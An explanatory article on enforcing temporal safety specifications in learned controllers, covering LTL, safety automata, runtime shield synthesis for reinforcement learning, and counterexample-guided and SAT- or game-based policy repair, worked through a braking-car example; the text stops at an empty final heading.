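# Runtime shields and offline repair for controllers with temporal safety specifications

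## What does a temporal safety specification require of a controller?

A controller picks an action for each state a system can be in, such as whether a car brakes or a valve opens. Researchers usually call a controller a policy if a learning algorithm produced it. Learned policies can perform very well on average and still fail in rare situations, and for a car a rare failure may be unacceptable. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, offer a way to state what must not happen and to check that it cannot. A temporal safety specification is one kind of requirement used in formal methods. It restricts sequences of states and actions, and any violation can be detected after finitely many steps. Two examples are "the car never hits the wall" and "once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds".

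Two strategies make a learned policy obey such a rule. A runtime shield sits outside the policy and blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the policy runs. Offline repair changes the policy before it runs, using violations found by a verifier, a program that checks the policy against the specification. Both start from the same model of the system and the same formal statement of the rule.

### The closed loop of policy and environment

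At every step, the policy receives the current state and picks an action, and the environment moves to a next state. The usual model of this process is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines an MDP by a finite set of states S with one initial state, a finite set of actions A, a function P that gives the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R. A policy is a function from S to A. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards along a run, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

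When the policy is fixed, only the environment's responses can vary. The policy and environment form a closed loop that generates runs, which are sequences of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. A specification is a set of permitted runs, and the loop satisfies it if every run the loop can generate is in the set.

A temporal safety specification is a much stricter requirement than a high return. In a driving simulation by Alshiekh and colleagues, each crash into a wall led to a penalty and a restart for the learning agent. Without a shield, the agent's accumulated reward rose over time, but it was still crashing when the simulation ended.

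Because the controller must satisfy the specification on every possible run, the exact probabilities in the MDP do not matter, only which transitions are possible. A violation of a safety specification takes finitely many steps, so if each of those steps has a positive probability, however small, the violation does too.

### Temporal logic, safety and liveness

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, wanted a notion of correctness for programs that run without end, such as operating systems, where there is no final output to check. His answer was to reason about how facts about the state hold over time. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which goes back to that paper, starts from atomic propositions, simple facts that hold or fail in a single state ("the valve is open"). It joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and adds operators for time. The survey by Manganaris, Giammarino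 and colleagues (2026), *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explains the main ones as follows:

- G φ, "always": φ holds now and at every later step.
- X φ, "next": φ holds at the next step.
- F φ, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later step.

The operators can be nested. Alshiekh and colleagues write part of the rule for a water valve as G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close), which means that whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it must stay closed for two more steps.

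In a longer example from Manganaris and colleagues, a robot in an office building has to visit two offices infinitely often, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and eventually visit the break room. If the robot enters the busy conference room at step 40, nothing it does afterwards can undo the violation. But if it hasn't reached the break room by step 40, or even step 40,000, it hasn't violated that requirement, because it can still visit the room later.

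Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned this difference into definitions. A property P is a *safety* property if every infinite run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. It is a *liveness* property if every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation that lies in P. In symbols, where σᵢ is the first i states of a run σ, α ranges over finite sequences and β over infinite ones:

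- Safety: if σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for all β.
- Liveness: for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

A *bad prefix*, a term from Kupferman and Vardi, is a beginning of a run that no continuation can make satisfy the property. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) restates this definition and proves that every safety property has a bad prefix, except the trivial property that permits all runs. However, a property that has a bad prefix is not always a safety property. In the office task, entering the busy conference room produces a bad prefix, but a robot that stays out of that room and never takes its break violates the task without producing one.

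According to *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024), a finite prefix can always refute a violated safety property but can never refute a liveness property. A component that monitors a run can therefore identify the step at which a safety violation occurs, and a verifier can provide a finite run as evidence. This is why runtime shields and offline repair both concentrate on safety. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. "Visit the break room eventually" is liveness, while "visit it within 50 steps" is safety, because any violation is known by the fiftieth step.

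Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a mixed requirement can always be split into these two parts. Safety properties are closed under intersection, so a designer can combine many safety rules into one specification. However, a safety property cannot require that something eventually happens unless it sets a deadline. For example, a car that stays parked forever satisfies "never hit the wall".

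### A rule that needs memory

The wall rule concerns one state at a time. Alshiekh and colleagues also tested a rule that spans several steps, under which a robot in a 9-by-9 grid must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. If we call the bomb cells *marked* and let m mean "the robot is on a marked cell", the rule is G ¬(m ∧ X m ∧ XX m). Whether the current step violates the rule also depends on the previous two steps, which the robot's current position alone does not show.

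A safety automaton supplies the missing count. It is a finite machine that reads the run step by step and enters an error state when the run violates the specification. Four states are enough for the marked-cell rule:

| Current state of the automaton | Robot is now on an unmarked cell | Robot is now on a marked cell |
|---|---|---|
| q0: last cell unmarked | q0 | q1 |
| q1: one step on marked cells | q0 | q2 |
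| q2: two consecutive steps on marked cells | q0 | error |
| error | error | error |

Once the automaton enters the error state, it stays there, just as a bad prefix stays bad however it is extended. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) define the automaton so that it never returns to its safe states after leaving them. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, represent a violation by a missing transition instead of an error state. They proved that, of the properties a deterministic automaton can express, such automata capture exactly the safety properties. Designers rarely need to construct the automaton by hand, since known algorithms can test whether an LTL formula is a safety formula and build its automaton.

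To apply the rule to the robot, we run the automaton alongside the environment model. The states of the resulting product are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. If action a takes the environment from s to s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), it takes the product from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the same probability, where q′ is the state that the automaton enters from q when it reads the label of s′ (marked or unmarked). The rule about three consecutive steps then becomes a rule about single states, namely never to enter a pair whose automaton state is the error state. *Verification of Asynchronous Systems with an Unspecified Component* (2017) relies on the same reduction, in which a system satisfies a safety property exactly when the error state is unreachable.

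Combining the environment with the automaton increases the number of states. A grid of 81 cells and an automaton of four states give up to 324 pairs. For a water tank with the valve rule, Alshiekh and colleagues got a product of 602 states, even after merging all the error states into one. The policy may also need more information. The right move on a marked cell can depend on how long the robot has been there, so Alshiekh and colleagues give the learner the automaton's state as well as the environment's.

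### The braking example and losing states

A small model of a car in front of a wall illustrates what such a specification requires. The state is a pair (d, v), where the distance d to the wall runs from 1 to 4 and the speed v from 0 to 2, which makes 12 states. An action changes v by −1 (brake), 0 (keep speed) or +1 (accelerate), except that v always stays within 0 to 2. Then d falls by the new v, and the car crashes if d is now at or below 0. Each action leads to exactly one next state, so this is an MDP in which every transition probability is 0 or 1. The specification is G(d > 0), which means "always d above 0". Its automaton needs only one safe state and the error state, so its product with the MDP has the 12 original states plus a crash state.

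The policy accelerates when d is 3 or more, keeps its speed at d = 2 and brakes at d = 1. The car may start at (4,0) or at (3,2), and it crashes from both:

| Start | Run under the policy |
|---|---|
| (4,0) | accelerate to (3,1), accelerate to (1,2), brake, crash at d = 0 |
| (3,2) | accelerate to (1,2), with v already at its maximum; brake, crash at d = 0 |

Both runs end with braking, but braking is not the mistake. At (1,2), it lowers the speed to 1 and the distance d to 0, while the other two actions leave the speed at 2 and reduce d to −1. Although (1,2) satisfies d > 0, it is a losing state, meaning that no choice of actions from it can rule out a later violation. All other states form the winning region, which an algorithm can compute by working backwards from the violations.

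The mistakes come one step earlier, at (3,1) and (3,2). At (3,1) the car could keep its speed and reach (2,1), and from there the policy would take it to (1,1) and then to a stop at (1,0). At (3,2) the car has to brake, which also takes it to (2,1).

Checking only the next state would miss all this. At (3,1), such a check allows acceleration because d will still be 1. One step later it rejects all three actions, leaving no safe action to substitute. Looking two steps ahead would be enough for this car, but not for a faster one. A car at speed v that brakes as hard as it can still covers (v−1) + (v−2) + … + 1 = v(v−1)/2 before it stops, so a crash is certain if d is no larger than that. At speed 5 this distance is 10, and a car starting from d = 10 crashes only at the fourth step. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car that is heading for a cliff and has to slow down long before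 any monitor could detect a fall.

In the braking example a losing state makes the crash certain, but when the environment also affects the run, a state is losing whenever the controller cannot rule out a violation. Waga and colleagues count a state as safe only if some strategy keeps the run safe whatever the environment does. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a water tank holds 100 litres and must stay below that level. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. If the controller opens the valve at 94 litres, up to 6 litres can come in before it may close the valve again. A little outflow would keep the tank below its limit, but the controller cannot guarantee any, so the state just after the opening is losing. The safe limit for opening the valve is therefore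 93 litres, which follows only when the product combines the level rule and the valve rule with the behaviour of the tank.

### States that cannot be enumerated

A program can go through 12 states, or 602, one by one. Model checking does this for the whole product. Manganaris and colleagues describe it as either confirming that all runs satisfy the specification or returning one that violates it. Many learned controllers work on states that, for several reasons, no program can list.

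Continuous inputs have no finite list of possible values. The policy in the driving simulation, for example, took the car's two coordinates and the cosine and sine of its heading, which are all real numbers. Digital images do have a finite list, but it is far too long to go through. A black-and-white picture of 16 by 16 pixels already has 2^256 possible values, about 10^77. If a policy has a memory, or sees only part of its environment, its next action can depend on everything it has seen so far, and the number of possible histories multiplies at each step. A language-model agent acts on a conversation, on files and on the output of its tools, and this text also has too many possible values to list. Twenty words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10^94 sequences.

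Induction can prove that a property always holds without listing every state. If the property holds in every initial state and every transition preserves it, it holds forever. Pnueli used this principle for systems that could have infinitely many states. The hard part is showing that every transition preserves the property. When a neural network picks the actions, this means proving something about the network's output over whole regions of inputs at once. Manganaris and colleagues report more generally that deep neural network policies are a challenge for traditional formal analysis.

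A specification can concern far fewer quantities than the policy takes as input. Alshiekh and colleagues trained an agent on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent received only screen images, while the shield used the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board, which the experimenters computed from the simulator's internal state. The shielded agent never broke the rules. A real submarine with only a camera would have to estimate those values from its images, and a proof about depth and oxygen would hold only as far as the estimates were right.

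## How does a runtime shield enforce the specification?

An algorithm builds a runtime shield from a model of the environment and the specification, without analyzing the policy whose actions the shield will check. The algorithm works out in advance which actions leave the controller a way to stay safe, so the shield only has to look up the result at each step.

### From circuits to learned policies

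*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer et al., 2015) introduced shields for hardware circuits that are too complex for model checking or that come from another company without source code. A shield reads the circuit's inputs and outputs and corrects a wrong output within the same time step. Its specification covers only a few critical properties. Generating a correct circuit directly would require a specification of everything the circuit should do, and writing that can be as hard as designing the circuit. Older enforcement methods halted a program at a violation or delayed its actions until they were known to be safe, which doesn't work for a circuit that must produce an output at every time step.

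One test used a traffic light controller for a highway and a farm road. The rules forbid green on both roads at once and require a step with both lights red before green passes from one road to the other. The experimenters planted a bug that made the controller switch green straight from the farm road to the highway in a rare situation. When the controller did this, the shield showed red on both roads for one step and then let the controller's green for the highway through.

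A shield generally has to act before the step that would violate the specification. The shield designed by Bloem and colleagues intervenes as soon as an output would take the system out of the winning region, which can be several steps earlier.

Their shields had no model of the environment, so they had to allow for any input following any other. This is enough for traffic lights, because the controller's outputs determine whether both roads have a green light. But a shield cannot rule out a car crashing into a wall without a model that links braking to distance. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore added an abstraction of the environment when they applied the method to reinforcement learning. An abstraction is a simpler, usually finite model that covers every behaviour of the real system and possibly others.

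Shields for reinforcement learning need simpler bookkeeping than hardware shields because they just follow the action that the environment executed. After each correction, a hardware shield tracks every state that the circuit might have been intended to reach, which helps keep later corrections few, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially. For rules about a bus arbiter, a circuit that shares a data line among several devices, synthesis took anywhere from 0.1 seconds to more than an hour, when the experimenters stopped it.

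### Computing the winning region

Alshiekh and colleagues represent the abstraction as an automaton too. It reads observations and actions, such as the water level and the valve setting, and never enters its error state on a run that the real environment can produce. Running it alongside the specification's safety automaton gives a product like the one in the previous section, but with the abstraction in place of the full MDP.

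The controller and the environment play a two-player game on the product. The controller chooses actions, and the environment chooses among the next observations that the abstraction permits. The controller wins if the game never reaches the specification's error state. Treating the environment as an opponent covers the worst case and does not imply that it has any intention.

The winning region follows by working backwards from the violations:

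1. Let W₀ contain every game state except the error state.
2. From Wᵢ, keep the states in which at least one action leads back into Wᵢ whatever the environment does. These form Wᵢ₊₁.
3. Repeat step 2 until no state drops out. The set that remains is the winning region W.

If Post(x, a) is the set of states that can follow state x after action a, step 2 reads

Wᵢ₊₁ = {x ∈ Wᵢ : Post(x, a) ⊆ Wᵢ for some action a}.

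Every round but the last removes at least one state, so the procedure always stops. The result is a fixed point, a set that another round would leave unchanged. According to Bloem and colleagues, a good implementation solves a safety game in time proportional to the number of its states and transitions. In a state x of the winning region W, the shield allows every action that cannot lead out of W: A(x) = {a : Post(x, a) ⊆ W}.

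In the braking example, W₀ contains all 12 states. The first round removes (1,2), the losing state from the previous section. The second round has to re-examine (3,1) and (3,2), the only states with an action that leads to (1,2). Both have a way out, since braking takes (3,1) to (3,0) and (3,2) to (2,1). Nothing more drops out, and the winning region has 11 states. The allowed actions are:

| Distance | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 |
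|---|---|---|---|
| d = 4 | all | all | all |
| d = 3 | all | brake, keep speed | brake |
| d = 2 | all | brake, keep speed | brake |
| d = 1 | brake, keep speed | brake | none (losing state) |

The shield therefore blocks the faulty policy's acceleration at (3,1) and allows only braking at (3,2). Changing one action per run is enough to prevent both crashes.

### The water tank

The water tank from the previous section shows the same computation with a rule that needs memory. Its full specification combines the overflow limit, the three-second valve rule, and a requirement that the tank never runs dry. The specification automaton has six states besides the error state, because it has to track whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one, two, or at least three seconds. The abstraction divides the water level into 100 steps of one litre. The game therefore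 has 602 states, which are the 600 combinations of automaton state and water level, the error state, and what Alshiekh and colleagues call the paradise state. The paradise state stands for observations that contradict the abstraction. The controller counts as having won there, because it only has to be correct in environments that fit the abstraction.

Most of the 602 states are winning. One dangerous situation arises at a level of 3 litres when the valve has been open long enough for the controller to close it. Closing it commits the controller to three seconds without inflow, during which up to 3 litres can drain. The shield therefore permits closing the valve only at 4 litres or more, just as it permits opening it only at 93 litres or less.

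### Before or after the policy

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. A *preemptive* shield comes before the policy and, at each step, gives it a list of allowed actions to choose from. For a learning algorithm, this amounts to a new MDP without the unsafe actions.

A *post-posed* shield comes after the policy. It forwards the policy's chosen action if that action is allowed and otherwise substitutes a safe one. This also works for a policy that has finished learning and wasn't built to take a list of allowed actions as input. To give the learner more influence over the substitute, Alshiekh and colleagues let it submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. If none of them is safe, the shield picks an action from outside the ranking.

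A learner behind such a shield needs a rule for what to record about the action that the shield rejected. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options, and under both of them the shield has to stay on after training:

- *Punishment.* The learner records a negative reward for the rejected action, so it learns to avoid the action without ever experiencing a violation. But nothing guarantees that the final policy is free of unsafe actions. It may, for instance, reach a state that it seldom or never visited in training.
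- *The substitute's reward.* The learner credits the rejected action with the reward that the safe action earned. In the braking example, accelerating at (3,2) would then look exactly as good as braking, because the shield turned every attempt to accelerate into braking. The learned policy may well accelerate there, which is harmless only as long as the shield is on.

Substituting actions can also put a controller out of sync with its environment. Bloem and colleagues observed this with a faulty bus arbiter that tried to start a data transfer too early. The shield suppressed the start, but the arbiter continued as if the transfer were under way. Although no rules were broken, the arbiter got back in sync only when the suppressed transfer would have ended. During training, a learning agent receives the action that the shield executed, which reduces the problem. A trained policy that remembers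 its own past choices would still need this information.

### The proofs

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct and interfere as little as possible. The correctness proof is a short induction. The run starts in the winning region, where every state has at least one allowed action because the fixed-point computation removes states without one. Every allowed action keeps the run in this region, however the environment responds. The error state is outside the region, so the run never reaches it. The proof does not depend on how the policy chooses actions, so it covers an untrained network as well as a trained one.

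It does need a starting state inside the winning region. A car that starts at (1,2) is beyond the help of any shield.

To prove minimal interference, suppose the shield blocks an action a. By the construction of the game, the environment can then bring about a violation after a using only observations that the abstraction permits. Alshiekh and colleagues build a second MDP that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and that gives every continuation permitted by the abstraction a positive probability. In this MDP, a violation after a has a positive probability no matter what the learner does later. Any shield that has to work in every environment covered by the abstraction must therefore block a as well.

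This result concerns a shield's *permissiveness*, which is how much safe behaviour the shield leaves unchanged. A shield that allows every action in A(x) is maximally permissive, so it never alters a policy that is safe in every environment the abstraction covers. It can still block actions that are harmless in the actual environment. For example, if someone always draws at least half a litre a second from the tank, opening the valve at 94 litres is harmless because the level can rise to 98.5 litres at most. The shield still blocks this action because the abstraction also covers an outflow of zero.

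The third argument is that a shield preserves a learning algorithm's convergence guarantee. The shield and the MDP together form another MDP, so any algorithm that is certain to converge on ordinary MDPs also converges with the shield in place. The learner must see the shield's state as well as the environment's, except in simple cases where the environment's state determines the shield's. When the shield chooses an action from outside the ranking, it must also draw it from a fixed probability distribution, since the combined system would otherwise not be an MDP. Shielding cannot supply a convergence guarantee that the algorithm lacks. The learner also converges only to the best policy under the shield, which can be worse than the best safe policy in the real environment if the abstraction is overcautious.

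### The experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in several simulations on a desktop computer. Only the version published in 2018 includes the Pac-Man game.

| Environment | Rules | Time to build the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-by-9 grid with bombs | no crashes; at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | no violations, faster learning |
| 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent | no crashes | 0.6 s | no violations; best path found in one of four set-ups |
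| Driving around a block | no contact with walls | 2 s | no crashes, faster learning |
| Water tank | level limits and valve rule | under 1 s | best policy reached sooner |
| Seaquest | surface before oxygen runs out; no surfacing without divers while oxygen lasts | not reported | no violations, unchanged score |
| Pac-Man-like maze | no collision with the ghost | under 7 s | maze cleared from the first episode on |

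In the grids, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order, and it learned with a table of estimated returns for each state and action. In the smaller grid, the robot trained with large penalties for violations instead of a shield still broke the rules and did not reach the highest reward the other versions achieved. The shielded robot learned faster, partly because it could update its estimates for several actions at once when the shield rejected its ranking of actions.

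The larger grid shows that equally safe shields can lead to different policies. The robot found the best path only when it submitted three ranked actions per step and received no penalty for rejected ones. With a single action per step, or with penalties, it took a longer path.

A shield may need much less information than the policy. In the driving experiment, the policy was a neural network that took the car's exact position and heading, while the shield received only the signals of eight sensors around the car, each of which triggered within 60 pixels of a wall. With such coarse input, the shield took only two seconds to build.

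Learning does not always depend on the shield. In the tank experiment, the energy cost had several local minima, and both standard learning algorithms tested found the best policy with or without the shield. Without it, they took much longer, and nothing prevented them from violating the specification during learning.

These experiments support the claims about learning better than they test the guarantee, because the abstraction was exact in both grids and Alshiekh and colleagues report no experiment with a wrong one.

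### When the environment departs from the abstraction

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reviews shielding as a method that ensures provable safety. That guarantee holds only while the abstraction covers everything the environment does. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for such a model the main downside of their approach, but they consider it unavoidable because without any model there is no way to know which actions are unsafe.

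A single failure can be enough to break the guarantee. Suppose the car in the braking example is at (3,2) and the shield commands it to brake, but the road is icy and the speed stays at 2. The car arrives at (1,2), where a crash is certain. The shield also stops blocking actions permanently once an observation contradicts the abstraction, because the game then moves to the paradise state, where every action counts as winning.

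A more cautious abstraction could account for the ice by letting braking fail at any step. But the failures could then continue until the car hits the wall, so every state in which the car is moving becomes losing. Only four states, all with speed 0, remain in the winning region, so the shield never lets the car start. A designer who finds this too strict can bound the probability of a violation instead of ruling violations out entirely, but this requires a different kind of shield.

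### Revising the specification while the system runs

A system can also detect that an assumption has failed and build a new shield. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) do this in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, using specifications in a fragment of LTL called GR(1) (Generalized Reactivity of rank 1). A GR(1) specification has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the controller satisfies these guarantees". Because the assumptions are written as formulas, a monitor can check them against the environment's observed behavior. Synthesis takes polynomial time for GR(1), but for full LTL it can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

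Their main example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. It has two guarantees and, among its assumptions, one that turns out to be false:

- G(highwater → X pump): after high water, the pump runs.
- G(methane → X ¬pump): after methane, the pump is off, because it could set off an explosion.
- G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane): high water and methane never occur together (the assumption).

If they do occur together, the two guarantees contradict each other and the shield's behaviour is undefined. The system then pauses the agent and starts a repair. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they allow what just happened. A synthesis tool checks whether some controller can still meet all the guarantees. If none can, the tool returns a strategy the environment could use to force a violation, and the learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees too. These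 steps repeat until a controller can meet the specification, and the tool then builds a new shield from it.

In the mine example, either guarantee could be weakened. The logic doesn't determine which one, so the choice requires a judgement about consequences. Georgescu and colleagues treat pumping in methane as the greater danger, so they weaken the pumping rule to G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump).

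The agents trained in a simulated mine where the assumption held and were then evaluated in one where it could fail, with ten training runs per method. A fixed shield enforced both original guarantees where possible and let the agent's action through where they clashed. It complied in every training episode but in none of the evaluation episodes. The adaptive shield complied in every evaluation episode and earned almost the same reward (−765, against −747 for the fixed shield; closer to zero is better). A fixed controller built from the repaired specification also complied, but its reward was only −1018 because it could not adjust its pumping to the price of energy.

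"Complied" refers to the repaired guarantees. When water and methane rise together, the pump stays off and the water keeps rising, which the original specification did not permit. Georgescu and colleagues prove that a repair admits the observed events, is achievable, and never makes an assumption or a guarantee stricter. They do not prove that a repair preserves the original guarantees, which would have been impossible in the mine.

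The second test used Seaquest. The original specification assumed that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the evaluation the rate doubled once 48 units were left. The fixed shields failed because their winning regions were computed from the wrong rate. The adaptive shield kept the submarine supplied with oxygen in every evaluation episode by dropping the goals of rescuing divers at the two deepest of four levels.

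The timing of the change was favourable, however. The submarine rises 4 units of depth per step, so it needs 23 steps to surface from the greatest depth of 92. At the doubled rate, this uses 46 units of oxygen, just under the 48 that remained. Had the rate doubled when 30 units remained, a submarine at the bottom would have been in a losing state before the monitor detected the change, even though the original shield would have allowed it to be there. Repair can only start from the state the system is in after the assumption fails. Pausing for repair is also a problem outside a simulator, because a car would keep moving while the program searched for a new specification. Georgescu and colleagues warn that the search could become a bottleneck for large specifications or frequent repairs.

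### Safety without progress

Since a car that stays parked satisfies the wall rule, a safety shield does nothing to make it drive off.

The shields of Georgescu and colleagues also keep the agent out of any state from which it can no longer achieve its liveness goals, such as a position from which the submarine could never again reach a diver, but they do not make the agent pursue those goals. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents shields that enforce liveness properties as well as safety ones, with an adjustable degree of interference. These shields are placed after a policy that picks its actions at random with learned probabilities. They were evaluated on a mobile robot benchmark.

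## How does counterexample-guided repair fix a finite-state controller?

Unlike a shield, counterexample-guided repair changes the faulty policy itself. A verifier looks for a counterexample, a run in which the policy violates the specification. A repair program then changes the policy so that this run can no longer happen, and the verifier checks the new version. These steps repeat until the verifier finds no violation.

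### Why start from a faulty controller?

A program could also use a simple form of synthesis to build a safe controller from scratch, picking any action that the shield would allow in each winning state. In the braking example, this could produce a policy that always brakes, so a car that starts at (4,0) never moves. Repair starts from a learned policy and tries to keep as much as possible of the behaviour that earned it a high return.

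Jobstmann, Griesmayer and Bloem (2005), in *Program Repair as a Game*, make a similar case for ordinary programs. Like a shield, a repair doesn't need a complete specification, only enough to determine the correct fix. Repair also leaves most of the program untouched, so programmers can still understand and modify it. But a repair may break a property nobody wrote down, so a designer has to review it.

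### The repair loop

On a finite model, the loop can work as follows:

1. Model-check the policy together with the environment. If no run violates the specification, return the policy.
2. Otherwise, take the violating run and walk back from the violation to the last state in which a different action would help. An action helps if it cannot lead directly to a violation or to a state already recorded as losing. Record every state without such an action as losing.
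3. Forbid the old action in the state where the walk stopped, replace it with one that helps, and go back to step 1.
4. If the walk reaches the start of the run without finding a helpful action, stop. The start state is losing and no repair exists.

The first of this loop's three guarantees is *soundness*. Every policy it returns satisfies the specification, because only step 1 can return a policy.

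The loop also terminates, because each failed check rules out at least the policy that failed, so no policy is checked twice. In the braking example, 12 states with three actions each give 3^12 = 531,441 policies, so the loop must stop after at most that many checks. The limit is much lower if the loop forbids single actions, because each repair then forbids at least one new state-action pair, and there are only 36 such pairs.

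Finally, the loop is *complete*, meaning it finds a repair whenever one exists. A forbidden action can lead to a violation whatever the policy does afterwards. A safe policy can therefore assign this action only to a state it never reaches, where any other action would work equally well.

All three arguments rely on a single run being enough to prove that a policy violates its specification, which is not true when the specification only limits the probability of a violation.

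### Repairing the braking example

The faulty policy, which accelerates whenever d is 3 or more, crashes from both start states, (4,0) and (3,2). Three checks are enough to repair it:

| Check | Counterexample | Change to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4,0), (3,1), (1,2), crash | at (3,1), keep speed instead of accelerating |
| 2 | (3,2), (1,2), crash | at (3,2), brake instead of accelerating |
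| 3 | none | none |

The first walk back begins at (1,2), where no action helps, so the program records the state as losing and moves on to (3,1). Keeping the speed there takes the car to (2,1) instead, so the program makes this change and forbids accelerating at (3,1). This excludes 177,147 policies, a third of the total, after a single check.

The second counterexample passes through (1,2) again. Keeping the speed at (3,2) would also lead to (1,2), which the program has already recorded as losing, so it rules out that action without another check. This leaves only braking. In the third check, both runs reach (2,1) and stop before the wall. The repair has changed two of the policy's 12 entries.

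Changing the action at (4,0) to keep the speed at 0 would also have removed the first counterexample, but the car would then stay parked forever. Walking back no further than necessary avoids this here, but nothing in the loop guarantees that a repaired policy still does its job well.

The guarantee also covers only the start states that the verifier checked. From (4,1), the repaired policy accelerates to (2,2), keeps its speed and crashes. If the car could start in any of the 11 winning states, the verifier would also find this run, and the repair would need a third change, braking at (2,2).

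### Deleting transitions

A program can also search for the whole repair at once instead of removing one counterexample at a time. Attie and Saklawi's *Model and Program Repair via SAT Solving* does this for Kripke structures. These consist of states, a start state, transitions between states, and labels for the atomic propositions that hold in each state. They have no separate actions. A repair deletes transitions so that the structure satisfies the specification and every state keeps at least one outgoing transition.

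Attie and Saklawi translate the problem into a Boolean formula and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of true and false that make such a formula true. The variable E(s,t) is true if the repair keeps the transition from s to t, and X(s,φ) is true if the property φ holds in state s after the repair. The formula connects the two kinds of variable. For example, "φ holds in every next state" becomes

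X(s, "next φ") ⇔ for every transition from s to t: E(s,t) ⇒ X(t,φ).

Deleting a transition makes E(s,t) false, so the state it led to no longer matters. Other parts of the formula prevent dead ends and require the specification to hold in the start state. The formula has a solution exactly when some set of deletions repairs the structure, so a complete SAT solver will either find such a set or prove that none exists.

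The method covers all of computation tree logic (CTL), which can also require that a run of a certain kind exists. Attie and Saklawi prove that repair for CTL is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. On a desktop computer of the time, their implementation took 3.6 seconds for randomly generated structures with 40 states and over three minutes for those with 80. Repair for a plain safety rule is much easier, since a program can compute the losing states with the fixed-point procedure and delete the transitions that lead into them. Abstract model repair tries to handle larger systems by working on a smaller abstraction.

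Deletion adds no behaviour, so every property that held on all runs before the repair still holds afterwards, even if nobody wrote it down. This partly answers the worry about unstated properties, but the guarantee doesn't carry over to a policy like the one in the braking example. That policy picks one action per state and each action has one result, so every state has a single outgoing transition, and deleting it would leave a dead end. The designer first has to add transitions for the other actions, which Attie and Saklawi allow, but the old properties may then fail.

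### Transitions that belong to the environment

Deleting a transition is useful only if the controller can prevent that transition. On the icy road from the previous section, braking at (3,2) can lead to either (2,1) or (1,2), and the Kripke structure contains both transitions. Deleting the transition to (1,2) removes the crash from the model, but it only changes an assumption about the road. The policy still brakes at (3,2), and the real car can still slip.

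To prevent this, Attie and Saklawi add the condition that E(s,t) must be true for every transition the controller cannot influence. For a policy, this requires splitting each step into the controller's choice of action, which the solver may delete, followed by the environment's possible responses, all of which the solver must keep. If braking can fail at (3,2), the solver now correctly reports that no repair exists for a car that starts there, because the state is losing.

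If a controller sees only part of the state, a repair might also delete an action in one state but keep it in another that the controller cannot tell apart from the first. Attie and Saklawi address this problem in multi-process programs where a process cannot read all of the others' variables. If a command's condition cannot be made more specific, they add a constraint that allows the repair to delete the command either everywhere or only in states that the repaired program never reaches.

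### Repair as a game

The game from the previous section separates the controller's choices from the environment's responses from the start. Jobstmann and colleagues repair programs with such a game. They start with a list of suspect expressions, possibly from a diagnosis tool, and treat each expression's value as unknown. The environment supplies the program's inputs, and the system supplies the unknown values. A winning strategy for the system gives values that make the program satisfy the specification on every input sequence, and they write these values into the program.

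In the braking example, the suspects would be entries of the policy. If a designer marks (3,1) and (3,2), the system can win the game by keeping the speed at (3,1) and braking at (3,2). If the designer marks only (1,2), because the crash happens there, the system cannot win. A search can be complete for the entries it is allowed to change and still miss a repair that requires changing other entries.

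One of the test programs requests and releases a lock in a loop that can run any number of times. A counter tracks whether the program holds the lock. Because of a misplaced line, the counter also goes down in rounds where the program doesn't request the lock. After two such rounds, the program tries to release a lock it doesn't hold. A programmer would move the line, but the repair algorithm set the counter to 1 after each request and to 0 at the end of each round, which also satisfies the specification.

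Jobstmann and colleagues also planted a fault in the arithmetic unit of a simple 16-bit processor. In this case, the repair took 200 seconds, slightly less than the model checker took to show that the processor was faulty (230 seconds) or to confirm the repair (210 seconds).

For invariants, which are rules of the form "p always holds", the algorithm finds a repair whenever the suspect expressions allow one. Running the safety automaton alongside the program extends this guarantee to rules that need memory, but a repair that depends on the automaton's state must add variables to store that state. Jobstmann and colleagues avoid adding variables because this can spread new assignments throughout a program. For specifications beyond invariants, they look for a *memoryless* repair, which depends only on the program's existing state. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete when the specification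 can require events to happen infinitely often, so they use a heuristic that can miss a repair but never returns a wrong one.

Even a correct strategy may be hard to read as code. The conditions for using each value can fill more than a hundred lines, even for small examples. The algorithm shortens them by choosing convenient values in states where several values are correct or that the program never reaches.

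### Making the fewest changes

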